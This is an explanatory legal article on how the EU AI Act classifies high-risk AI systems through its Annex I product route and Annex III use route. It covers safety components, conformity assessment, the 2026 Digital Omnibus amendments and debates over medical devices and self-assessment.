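# High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: the Annex I product route and the Annex III use route

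## What does "high-risk" mean in the AI Act, and what are the two routes?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of it in July 2026.

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend on the risk it poses. The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems are the second level, and companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet a long list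 of requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mostly carry transparency duties. Most AI poses minimal risk and has few or no obligations. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those that power ChatGPT.

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. On the Annex I product route, the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. On the Annex III use route, the system serves a purpose listed in that annex, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Neither route starts from a measurement of how dangerous the particular system is.

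### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

A firm that develops software to rank job applicants and sells it under its own name is a provider, and most of the Act's duties fall on providers. A supermarket chain that uses the software to hire cashiers is a deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so it does not cover someone who uses an AI tool at home to polish a CV.

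Classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. If a provider's brochure offers a text-analysis tool for ranking job candidates, then ranking candidates is an intended purpose. An employer who uses the tool for hiring when the provider offers it only for sorting customer complaints has gone outside the intended purpose, and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

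Because the definition of intended purpose relies on the provider's own documents, a provider could word them to avoid high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not help if the examples and marketing promote them. This matters most for general-purpose assistants, which can be used for many of the purposes listed in Annex III. The Commission's reading is fairly bold, because the definition refers to uses the provider has specified, and a court might not fully accept it.

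### What the status requires

Chapter III of the Act sets out the requirements. The provider must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9);
- train and test it on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10);
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and supply usable instructions (Articles 11 to 13);
- design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

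The provider must also have a quality management system and keep monitoring the product after sale. For most systems on the use route, it must also register the system in an EU database.

Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. Some deployers on the use route must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

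How these duties apply to a high-risk product depends on which section of Annex I, the list of product laws behind the product route, covers it. They apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but apply to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only through those sectors' own rules. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching AI Act duties in those cases.

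Before any sale, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. This procedure is much older than AI law. A lift maker, for example, completes one before the lift carries its first passenger. In some cases a notified body does the checking. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work, like the testing company that examines a pacemaker before hospitals can buy it. In other cases the provider checks its own system, which is called internal control. Many toy makers already check their products this way.

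Self-checking is easier with a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a toy maker follows the EN 71 standards on toy safety, its toys are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Providers of high-risk AI are supposed to get the same kind of help.

### The two routes compared

| | Product route (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Use route (Article 6(2), Annex III) |
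|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law requires a third-party assessment | The provider intends the system for a listed use |
| Main harm in view | Injury, ill health, damage to property | Violations of fundamental rights, with some safety risks |
| Who normally checks | Depends on the product's own law: often a notified body, sometimes the manufacturer | The provider, by internal control; a notified body for some biometric systems |
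| Does the filter apply? | No | Yes |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The filter in Article 6(3) exempts systems listed in Annex III that do only minor or preparatory work and do not profile people. The 2026 amendment narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component". A system can meet the tests for both routes. If it falls under Section A of Annex I and also serves a use listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product law's assessment procedure.

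### Where the design came from

The product route builds on the New Legislative Framework, a system of EU product law that was decades old when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Under that system, a manufacturer may sell a product anywhere in the Union once it has shown that the product meets the essential requirements of every law that covers it. AI added a new source of the safety risks that product law already addressed. Recital 47, one of the numbered reasons at the front of the 2024 Act, gives the examples of autonomous robots that must operate safely in complex surroundings and diagnostic systems that must be accurate. Under recital 50, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if product law already requires a third party to assess the product.

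With this approach, legislators did not need new risk criteria for products such as lifts or pressure vessels. However, an AI system's classification under the AI Act can differ from the product's risk class under its own law. EU medical device law requires outside assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, so AI in a medium-risk device can be "high-risk" under the AI Act. Under Recital 51, the AI label does not change how the product's own law ranks the product.

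Product law was much less useful for regulating software that decides who gets a loan or a university place. Such software causes no physical injury and often isn't part of a regulated product. The 2021 proposal therefore added a second group, stand-alone systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights, and listed their uses in an annex. Recital 48 of the final Act lists many of the rights at stake, including privacy, non-discrimination, workers' rights and the presumption of innocence. Under Recital 52, a stand-alone system belongs in the annex if its intended purpose creates a high risk of harm, judged by the harm's severity and probability, and its use falls within one of the Act's predefined areas.

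The legislature judged the risk of each use itself for the Annex III route, but relied on judgements already built into other laws for the product route. The two routes don't divide neatly into rights and safety, because Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, where the concern is physical harm.

Both routes were in the Commission's proposal, but some details changed during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, traces the three regulated risk tiers to the proposal and the chapter on general-purpose models to later changes by Parliament and Council. The proposal listed the product laws in Annex II, which became Annex I. It also treated every listed use as high-risk. The filter was added during the negotiations because, according to recital 53, some systems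 in the listed areas do not materially influence a decision, such as software that only detects duplicate applications.

### When the rules start

Under the original Act, the use route was to apply from 2 August 2026 and the product route from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus delayed the use route by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the product route by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

Parliament and Council gave two main reasons in recitals 2 and 40 of the amending law. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. They argued that without these, compliance would cost much more than planned.

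According to a European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are not ready. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which leaves providers on the use route only three months to apply it. The legislature told the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but set no consequence if it doesn't. Providers may well find themselves short of time to prepare again in late 2027.

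Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the start date for their route only if their design changes significantly after that date. The 2026 amendment clarified that this exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual copy. A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the start date can therefore keep selling new units without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. For example, the provider of a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be signing up new customers in 2030 without ever having done a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

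This rule is easier to apply to hospital scanners than to software. A scanner has a model number, while an online service may change every week, so applying the rule to it depends largely on which changes are significant. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system in the grace period never had such an assessment, so the usual baseline for judging changes is missing.

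### The Commission's guidelines

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, senior Commission official Renate Nikolay indicated a week before the deadline that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty and that the work would take longer. The Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May 2026, with separate parts for the general principles, the product route and the use route. It took comments until 23 July, a month longer than first planned.

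In September 2026, the European Commission's AI Act help desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still had only the draft guidelines. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of 2026.

Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies have little other guidance. In *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the draft the main reference currently available for interpreting the Act. The Commission also wrote it partly for the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

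The draft's one clear defect is that it is out of date. The Commission published it two months before the amending law, and although it mentions the new start dates, it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the grace period. A provider who relied on that paragraph would wrongly conclude that a system first sold in early 2027 gets no grace period.

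## When does AI in a regulated product count as high-risk?

An AI system must meet both conditions in Article 6(1) to be high-risk on the product route. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. Much of the AI inside regulated products fails the first condition because it has little to do with safety.

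### Safety components

Some AI systems are themselves regulated products. For example, software used to look for tumours in hospital scans is a medical device, even without any hardware. Other AI on this route is part of a larger product and counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. How the component reaches the customer makes no difference. The European Commission's draft guidelines include software updates, add-ons and remote services, and contain no general exemption for consumer products.

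Under one of the two alternative definitions in Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function. Since July 2026 this has meant that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its work area is a clear case. The Commission also includes AI that detects when a safety-related part is wearing out. Because the provider decides the intended purpose, it has much control over whether a component meets this definition.

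A component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever the provider built it for. The Commission's example is AI that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may have wanted only efficient journeys, but doors that close on a passenger can cause injury. Malfunctions include wrong outputs, delays and a gradual loss of accuracy, as well as breakdowns. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss doesn't count.

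The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added two paragraphs to Article 6 because they thought the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk (recital 7 of the amending law). Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". For most products, the result is the same as in the draft guidelines. For example, AI that controls lift doors is a safety component, but AI that recommends music in a toy is not.

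### Features that can damage only property

The definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to property as well as to people, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI program in a gas boiler learns when a family is at home and schedules the heating accordingly. While they are on holiday in January, it wrongly switches the heating off, and the pipes freeze and burst. The ground floor floods, but nobody is hurt.

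Under Article 3(14) alone, a convenience feature that can damage only property would be a safety component, because its failure endangers property. But Article 6(1a) excludes it because its only use is convenience. Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion, so as the Act is worded, the feature is not a safety component.

If being able to flood a house meant that a function was never "non-safety related", and so fell outside Article 6(1a), the same would be true of any function able to injure someone, and Article 6(1b) would be pointless. It is more plausible that "health and safety" in Article 6(1b) is shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition, because recital 7 refers to property. But a court would probably take the difference in wording seriously, because the legislature rewrote the definition and added Article 6(1b) in the same law, and mentioned property only in the definition.

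The provider's marketing can change whether a program has a safety function. If the boiler maker advertises the same program as frost protection, the program has one, because preventing property damage becomes part of its intended purpose.

### When is a third-party assessment "required"?

EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, known as modules A to H. Module A is internal control. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, describes it as suited to simple products that pose a low risk to the public. Nearly all the other modules involve a notified body at the design stage, the production stage or both.

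Some products need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to safety. A wireless speaker, for example, might need it because it could interfere with other radio signals. Under the new Article 6(1c), such products do not meet the second condition. The Commission notes in the draft that the Radio Equipment Directive already lets manufacturers check the safety aspects themselves. Most wireless gadgets should therefore now fall outside the product route.

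Classification is harder under laws that let manufacturers choose between assessing a product themselves and using a notified body. Under the Toy Safety Regulation, a manufacturer can assess certain toys itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess them.

The Commission would treat a third-party assessment as "required" for these toys. It argues in paragraphs 50 to 59 of the draft that the decisive factor is whether product law puts the product under enhanced scrutiny before sale. It considers self-assessment against compulsory harmonised standards equivalent to a third-party assessment for this purpose. Manufacturers may choose their procedure, but this does not change whether the AI is high-risk. The Commission's best evidence is recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, where the legislature wrote that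 opting out of a third-party assessment "should not affect the classification as a high-risk AI system".

The Commission's reading does not fit the ordinary meaning of Article 6(1). A toy maker that can lawfully do without a notified body is not "required" to use one. Article 6(1) does not mention enhanced scrutiny or equivalent mechanisms. A recital about toys is not binding, and it is weak support for interpreting a law that covers many other products. The Commission's reading also makes more products high-risk, although the 2026 amendments were meant to keep the category narrow.

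Even so, the amended Act fits the Commission's reading much better. When a Section A product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer keep its choice of procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body. If "required" meant that product law left no alternative to a notified body, no manufacturer of a high-risk product would have that option, and this part of Article 43(3) would have no effect. Recital 20 of the amending law confirms that a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically have to go to a notified body.

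Classification also can't easily depend on which conformity assessment procedure the manufacturer picks. If it did, two identical toys could have different statuses, and a toy maker could take its AI out of the high-risk category just by following a toy standard.

The amended text covers self-assessment that depends on harmonised standards, but it does not support the draft in treating other mechanisms as equivalent to a third-party assessment. This dispute matters less than it did in May 2026. The draft names three product laws that make self-assessment depend on standards, covering toys, machinery and radio equipment. Machinery has since moved to Section B, and Article 6(1c) removes much of the radio equipment, so toys are the main example left.

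### High-risk AI that the manufacturer assesses itself

It follows that an AI system on the product route can be high-risk without any outside body examining it before sale. This is possible only if:

- the product's own law offers a procedure without a third party;
- the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements of that law;
- the manufacturer has also applied AI Act standards that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt.

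No manufacturer can rely on AI Act standards for this yet. The European Parliament listed only one as published by late October 2026, the quality management standard. It covers a duty under Article 17, so it cannot meet the condition. If there are still no suitable standards in August 2028, and no common specifications, a company that makes a toy containing high-risk AI will have to use a notified body. That would be hard to reconcile with another sentence of Article 43(3), under which the presence of high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to choose a third-party assessment.

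When a notified body carries out the assessment, it follows the procedure in the product's own law and checks the AI requirements as part of it. Bodies that already work under a Section A law can also check the AI requirements, provided that the authorities have assessed points such as their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start.

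### A gas boiler, step by step

Suppose the boiler has a second AI program, which adjusts combustion to burn less gas. The Commission uses a similar pair of examples in the draft.

| Step | Combustion program | Heating scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Does an Annex I law cover the boiler? | Yes, the gas appliances regulation | Yes, the same law |
| Does the AI have a safety function? | No, its purpose is to save gas | No, its purpose is comfort and lower bills |
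| Would a failure endanger health and safety? | Yes, if it could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Normally not |
| Is it a safety component? | Yes, because of Article 6(1b) | No, because of Article 6(1a) |
| Does the boiler need a third-party assessment on safety grounds? | Yes | Yes, but this condition is not enough alone |
| Is the AI high-risk? | Yes | No |

The combustion program's status depends on the boiler's design. If a separate mechanical device cuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes dangerous, the manufacturer could argue that an AI fault would not endanger anyone, but it would need good evidence of how the boiler behaves when parts fail. The scheduler could also become a safety component. Healthy adults can cope with a cold house for a night, but a heating failure in a hard winter could endanger a frail person who lives alone. The Commission mentions thermostats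 and vulnerable users in a footnote on this point.

The gas appliances regulation, Regulation (EU) 2016/426, does not allow self-assessment. A notified body must examine the design of a mass-produced boiler and take part in the production checks. That assessment would also cover the AI Act's requirements for the combustion program. If the boiler maker sells the program as part of the boiler under the maker's own name, the maker is also the program's provider under Article 25(3), even if another firm wrote the software.

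If a toy ride-on car uses AI to brake before it hits an obstacle, braking is a safety function, so the AI is high-risk on the Commission's reading. But if the Toy Safety Regulation allows self-assessment for that type of toy, the manufacturer does not need a notified body once it has applied both the toy and the AI standards.

### Section A and Section B

The two sections of Annex I have the same test for high-risk status but different consequences. Section A now contains eleven laws based on the New Legislative Framework. The products in Section B, such as cars and trains, have their own approval systems.

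Under Article 2(2), little of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI in a Section B product beyond the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the final articles, many of which amend the sectors' own laws. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. Until a sector has such rules, an AI system can be classified as high-risk without its manufacturer having any AI-specific duties as a result.

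Article 2(2) mentions Article 6(1) but not the new Article 6(1a) to (1c). The omission is probably a drafting slip, because Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation". Still, a car maker that wants to rely on Article 6(1c) has a less certain case than a toy maker.

### Why machinery moved

Machinery was the first entry in Section A of Annex I until the Digital Omnibus moved it to Section B in July 2026. Parliament and Council explained in recital 42 of the Omnibus that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act might overlap and that the sector needed simpler rules. This reasoning has some merit, because the Machinery Regulation already requires a third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. But in recital 37 of the Omnibus, they wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, which makes it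 harder to see why machinery needed special treatment.

The Commission must still add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or Council objects. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the product route starts. This is stricter than the instruction for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

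One argument against the move is timing. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend the period by two more, so the Commission needs to finish the act by about spring 2028. The amending law contains no fallback if the act is late, and the Commission has already missed its deadline for the classification guidelines.

Factory workers may also lose some protection. The list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. That article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. After the move, the AI Act no longer imposes this duty for an AI safety component in a factory robot. Trade unions have reason to object, unless other workplace law provides the same protection.

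### Medical devices and the complaint of double regulation

Medical device makers want the same treatment. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the examples of continuous glucose monitors and pathology software that detects cancer. Makers of such software must already prove its clinical validity and monitor it after sale. The industry association argues that a separate conformity procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

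The complaint is overstated on procedure, because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the existing device assessment. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, makes the same point. But the AI Act does add requirements, and Team-NB expects its members may need a completely new designation under it.

For the laws that stayed in Section A, the legislature chose a more limited remedy. Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already has matching ones, provided overall protection does not fall. A device maker might, for example, be able to rely on its existing risk management instead of repeating it under Article 9. No duties change until the Commission adopts delegated acts naming the systems and duties concerned. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the paperwork required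 by the AI Act and product law.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed going further by moving the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics to Section B of Annex I, as part of a wider revision of device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to these devices, but the Commission could add AI rules to device law later. Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network (2026). The Council wanted devices to stay under both laws, and MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

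Opponents of the move doubt that device law would fill the gap. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by the campaign group Health Action International, warns that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Team-NB disagrees, arguing that developers would face the same requirements in either section because device law would have absorbed them. Whether it would depends on whether the Commission has to write the new rules. The Commission must write them for machinery by a set deadline, but the December 2025 proposal would only allow it to do so for devices, so Health Action International's concern is well founded unless lawmakers add a similar duty.

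The proposal is still under consideration in the revision of device law, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected to become the main forum for settling the overlap. On 30 September 2026, as EU health ministers began a meeting, the German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members have a commercial interest in testing, warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Parliament's health committee has since approved its version of the revision, which keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Any change also needs the Council's agreement, and for now medical devices remain in Section A.

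## Which uses does Annex III list, and why do most providers assess themselves?

On the use route, the provider compares the system's intended purpose with Annex III rather than with product law. The annex has 25 entries in eight areas. The table gives one entry from each area, next to an unlisted use from the same field.

| Area | A listed use | A use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices | Unlocking a phone with the owner's face |
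| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the water supply | Forecasting a water company's income |
| Education and training | Scoring exams | Writing practice questions for a class |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Answering staff questions about holiday rules |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Predicting when patrol cars need repairs |
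| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and interpret the law | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

An AI system is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose is one of the listed uses, so belonging to a listed area such as education is not enough. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive in its draft guidelines. A school's AI is therefore high-risk on this route only if its purpose is to decide on admissions, evaluate learning, judge what level of education suits a person or detect cheating in tests. The annex also excludes some uses, including fraud detection, travel document checks and campaign logistics.

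Several entries cover only public authorities and those who act on their behalf. Software for assessing benefit claims is therefore still covered when a city hires a private firm to do the assessments. Listing a use in Annex III does not make it legal. The annex includes lie detectors for the police, for example, but only where other EU or national law allows them.

### Two borderline cases

A bank might use one AI system to score people who want a mortgage and another to score companies that want a loan. Annex III covers the first, because its entry on credit applies to "natural persons", but not the second, as long as that system works from the company's balance sheets and accounts. A single system that scores both is high-risk.

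It is less clear whether the annex covers credit scoring for small businesses. The Commission accepts that sole traders are natural persons even when they act commercially, but it would exclude a system that scores them using only business data. It would also exclude scoring an owner who personally backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The annex gives little support for either exception, since it refers to the person whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, not to the type of data or the beneficiary. Sole traders usually owe business debts personally, so a bad score hurts them just as much when it is based only on business data.

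Adding one function can change a system's status. For example, a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is verifying a travel document, which the annex excludes. If the gate also searches a database of wanted criminals for that face, it is being used to identify the traveller, and identifying people at the border is a listed use.

### Why human review does not take a system off the list

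A tool that ranks CVs is on the Annex III list even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes the final choice, because the tool is still intended for selecting job applicants. The Commission reasons that human involvement changes neither a system's purpose nor the area in which people use it.

There is also a practical reason why human review alone does not keep a system from being high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. If human review were enough to avoid high-risk status, a provider could escape the other requirements by meeting this one. The division of work between the person and the system matters only for the filter, where it can help show that the AI does a minor or preparatory task.

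### General-purpose systems

A general-purpose assistant can rank CVs, mark essays and summarise evidence even if its provider intended none of these uses. Under the draft guidelines, banning them in the terms of service may not keep the assistant out of Annex III, because the terms are only one of the documents that count in deciding what the provider intends. If the provider's website offers a template for ranking applicants, that is good evidence that the provider intends the assistant for hiring.

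The Commission's draft goes further than this example requires, because it would count high-risk uses as intended "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. But the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose. Almost any listed use that involves text is now foreseeable for a capable assistant, so foreseeability cannot distinguish intended uses from other uses. The Commission's position is more convincing when a provider advertises its assistant for every task, because the provider has specified a purpose that includes hiring.

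A customer can also make an assistant high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that turns an assistant into a hiring tool becomes the tool's provider. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended this article to make the assistant's original provider help the new one. Once the use route starts in December 2027, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Large AI companies therefore have a good reason to forbid such uses, and a small firm that ignores the ban has no right to this help with its conformity assessment.

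If the same company develops both the assistant and the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the assistant. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and the courts.

### Who checks a listed use?

Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system does too. It also confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. The provider can hire an outside auditor, but the Act does not require one.

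Biometric systems on the list are an exception, because their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. If neither is available, or the provider has followed them only in part, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

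In October 2026 the only published standard covered quality management, so no provider of a biometric system could yet qualify for internal control. Unless suitable standards or common specifications are ready by 2 December 2027, all new biometric systems on the list will need an outside assessment. Once they are ready, biometrics could also move largely to self-assessment.

When a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems already on sale, acts as the notified body. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment. The amended Act requires the Commission to pass the work to a notified body, which the company pays.

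Under these rules, it matters which entry a system falls under. Cameras that search a crowd for wanted people carry out remote biometric identification, which falls under biometrics. The border gate probably does not, because the Act defines remote identification as working without a person's active involvement, and a traveller at a gate stops and looks into the camera. The gate would then fall only under migration and border control, and its provider could assess it without outside review.

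### Systems that meet both tests

Emergency triage, which means deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first, is a listed use of AI. Triage software is normally also a medical device because it guides decisions about treatment. Under the last subparagraph of Article 43(3), which the Digital Omnibus added, the provider then follows the procedure in medical device law, which normally requires a notified body to check the software. If triage were only a listed use, the provider would check the software alone.

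The new rule does not specify whether the duties begin on the use route's start date or on the product route's, which is eight months later. The earlier date is the safer assumption, because triage software is high-risk under Article 6(2) whether or not it is also a medical device.

There may also be a loophole for biometric products. The rule applies to any high-risk system "covered by" a Section A law and does not expressly require the system to be high-risk on the product route. For example, a wireless camera that reads shoppers' emotions falls under a listed use, emotion recognition, but it is also radio equipment, and the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess the safety aspects themselves. Read literally, the rule could allow self-assessment in place of assessment by a notified body. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since recital 18 describes the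 change as a clarification, and a court might well read "covered by" more narrowly.

Section B products have no such rule. A system in a lorry might brake when the driver falls asleep and also report each driver's performance to the employer. The braking makes it a safety component of a vehicle, and monitoring workers' performance is a use listed in Annex III. Under Article 2(2), most of the AI Act does not apply to a system that is high-risk because of a Section B product. The text does not clearly prevent an added brake function from freeing the employer's monitoring tool from the high-risk rules, though that would be an odd result.

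### Are the outside checks in the wrong place?

A notified body has to examine the AI that controls combustion in a gas boiler, but no outside body has to examine software that helps officials decide asylum claims, even though a wrong answer could send someone back to persecution. Critics object that the Act concentrates independent checks on physical safety, while the makers of systems that affect jobs, benefits and asylum mostly check their own work.

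The objection to self-assessment dates back to the proposal stage. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule, but the legislature kept self-assessment.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue on more technical grounds that a single inspection reveals little about an AI system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so an assessor also needs to look at how the provider responds when the system's behaviour changes. A notified body that assesses a biometric system does this, and continues to audit the provider afterwards. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, and only once. The two procedures do differ in the way the paper describes, though Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues,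 who write in a personal capacity, work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves certifiers and would gain work from more outside assessment.

The Digital Omnibus has since widened that difference. Jacobs and colleagues also complained that some product assessments left out the quality management system. The amended Article 43(3) now requires that system to be assessed for Section A products and applies the Act's provisions on continued audits to them, but the amendment changed nothing for hiring tools or benefits software.

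The legislature explained its choice of self-assessment in recital 125. Professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and other high-risk systems pose different kinds of risk, so the legislature thought it appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". This is a fair description of the certification industry, since a laboratory that tests pressure valves has no obvious expertise in discrimination. But the legislature did accept outside assessment for biometrics, where the main risks are also to privacy and equal treatment, so it cannot have thought certifiers incapable of assessing such risks.

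Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation, although Parliament or Council could block the change. The Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both factors could delay a change for a long time. Evidence that self-assessment fails will come mainly from complaints, incidents and inspections after people have been harmed. Notified bodies also have little reason to hire experts on recruitment or welfare while no provider in those areas needs their services. The new list of codes that defines what a notified body may assess has entries for regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but none for the other listed uses. The Commission can add codes, and doing so early would be a sensible first step if it means to use Article 43(6).

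More notified bodies would not guarantee independence either. As Jacobs and colleagues note, earlier scholars criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A certifier that is too strict may lose customers. Public authorities do not have this problem, which is an argument for using them more widely than the Act does.

### Can certification test for harm to rights?

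No test for discrimination is as simple as an inspector filling a pressure vessel with water to see whether it holds, partly because discrimination can be measured in several ways.

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 10 applicants in the first group and 20 in the second would fail to repay. A perfectly accurate system would approve 90 people from the first group and 80 from the second. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse 10 people in the first group who would repay, lend to 10 people in the second who wouldn't, or do some of each. An auditor can measure both accuracy and approval rates, but can't tell from those measurements which of the two the bank should equalise. That is a legal and political choice, and if the law leaves it open, it may fall to the people who write the technical standards.

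Much of the harm also depends on the deployer. The provider of a hiring tool can show that its scores are equally accurate for men and women, but it cannot know that one employer will reject everyone who scores below 80 without reading their applications.

Certification could still catch many problems. An outside assessor can check whether the training data left out older workers, whether error rates differ between groups and whether a human reviewer can overrule the system. Providers already have to examine most of these things, but an independent body would be less tempted to overlook a bad result. The difficulty of measuring fairness is a reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a system is fair, but it is a weaker reason to have no outside check at all.

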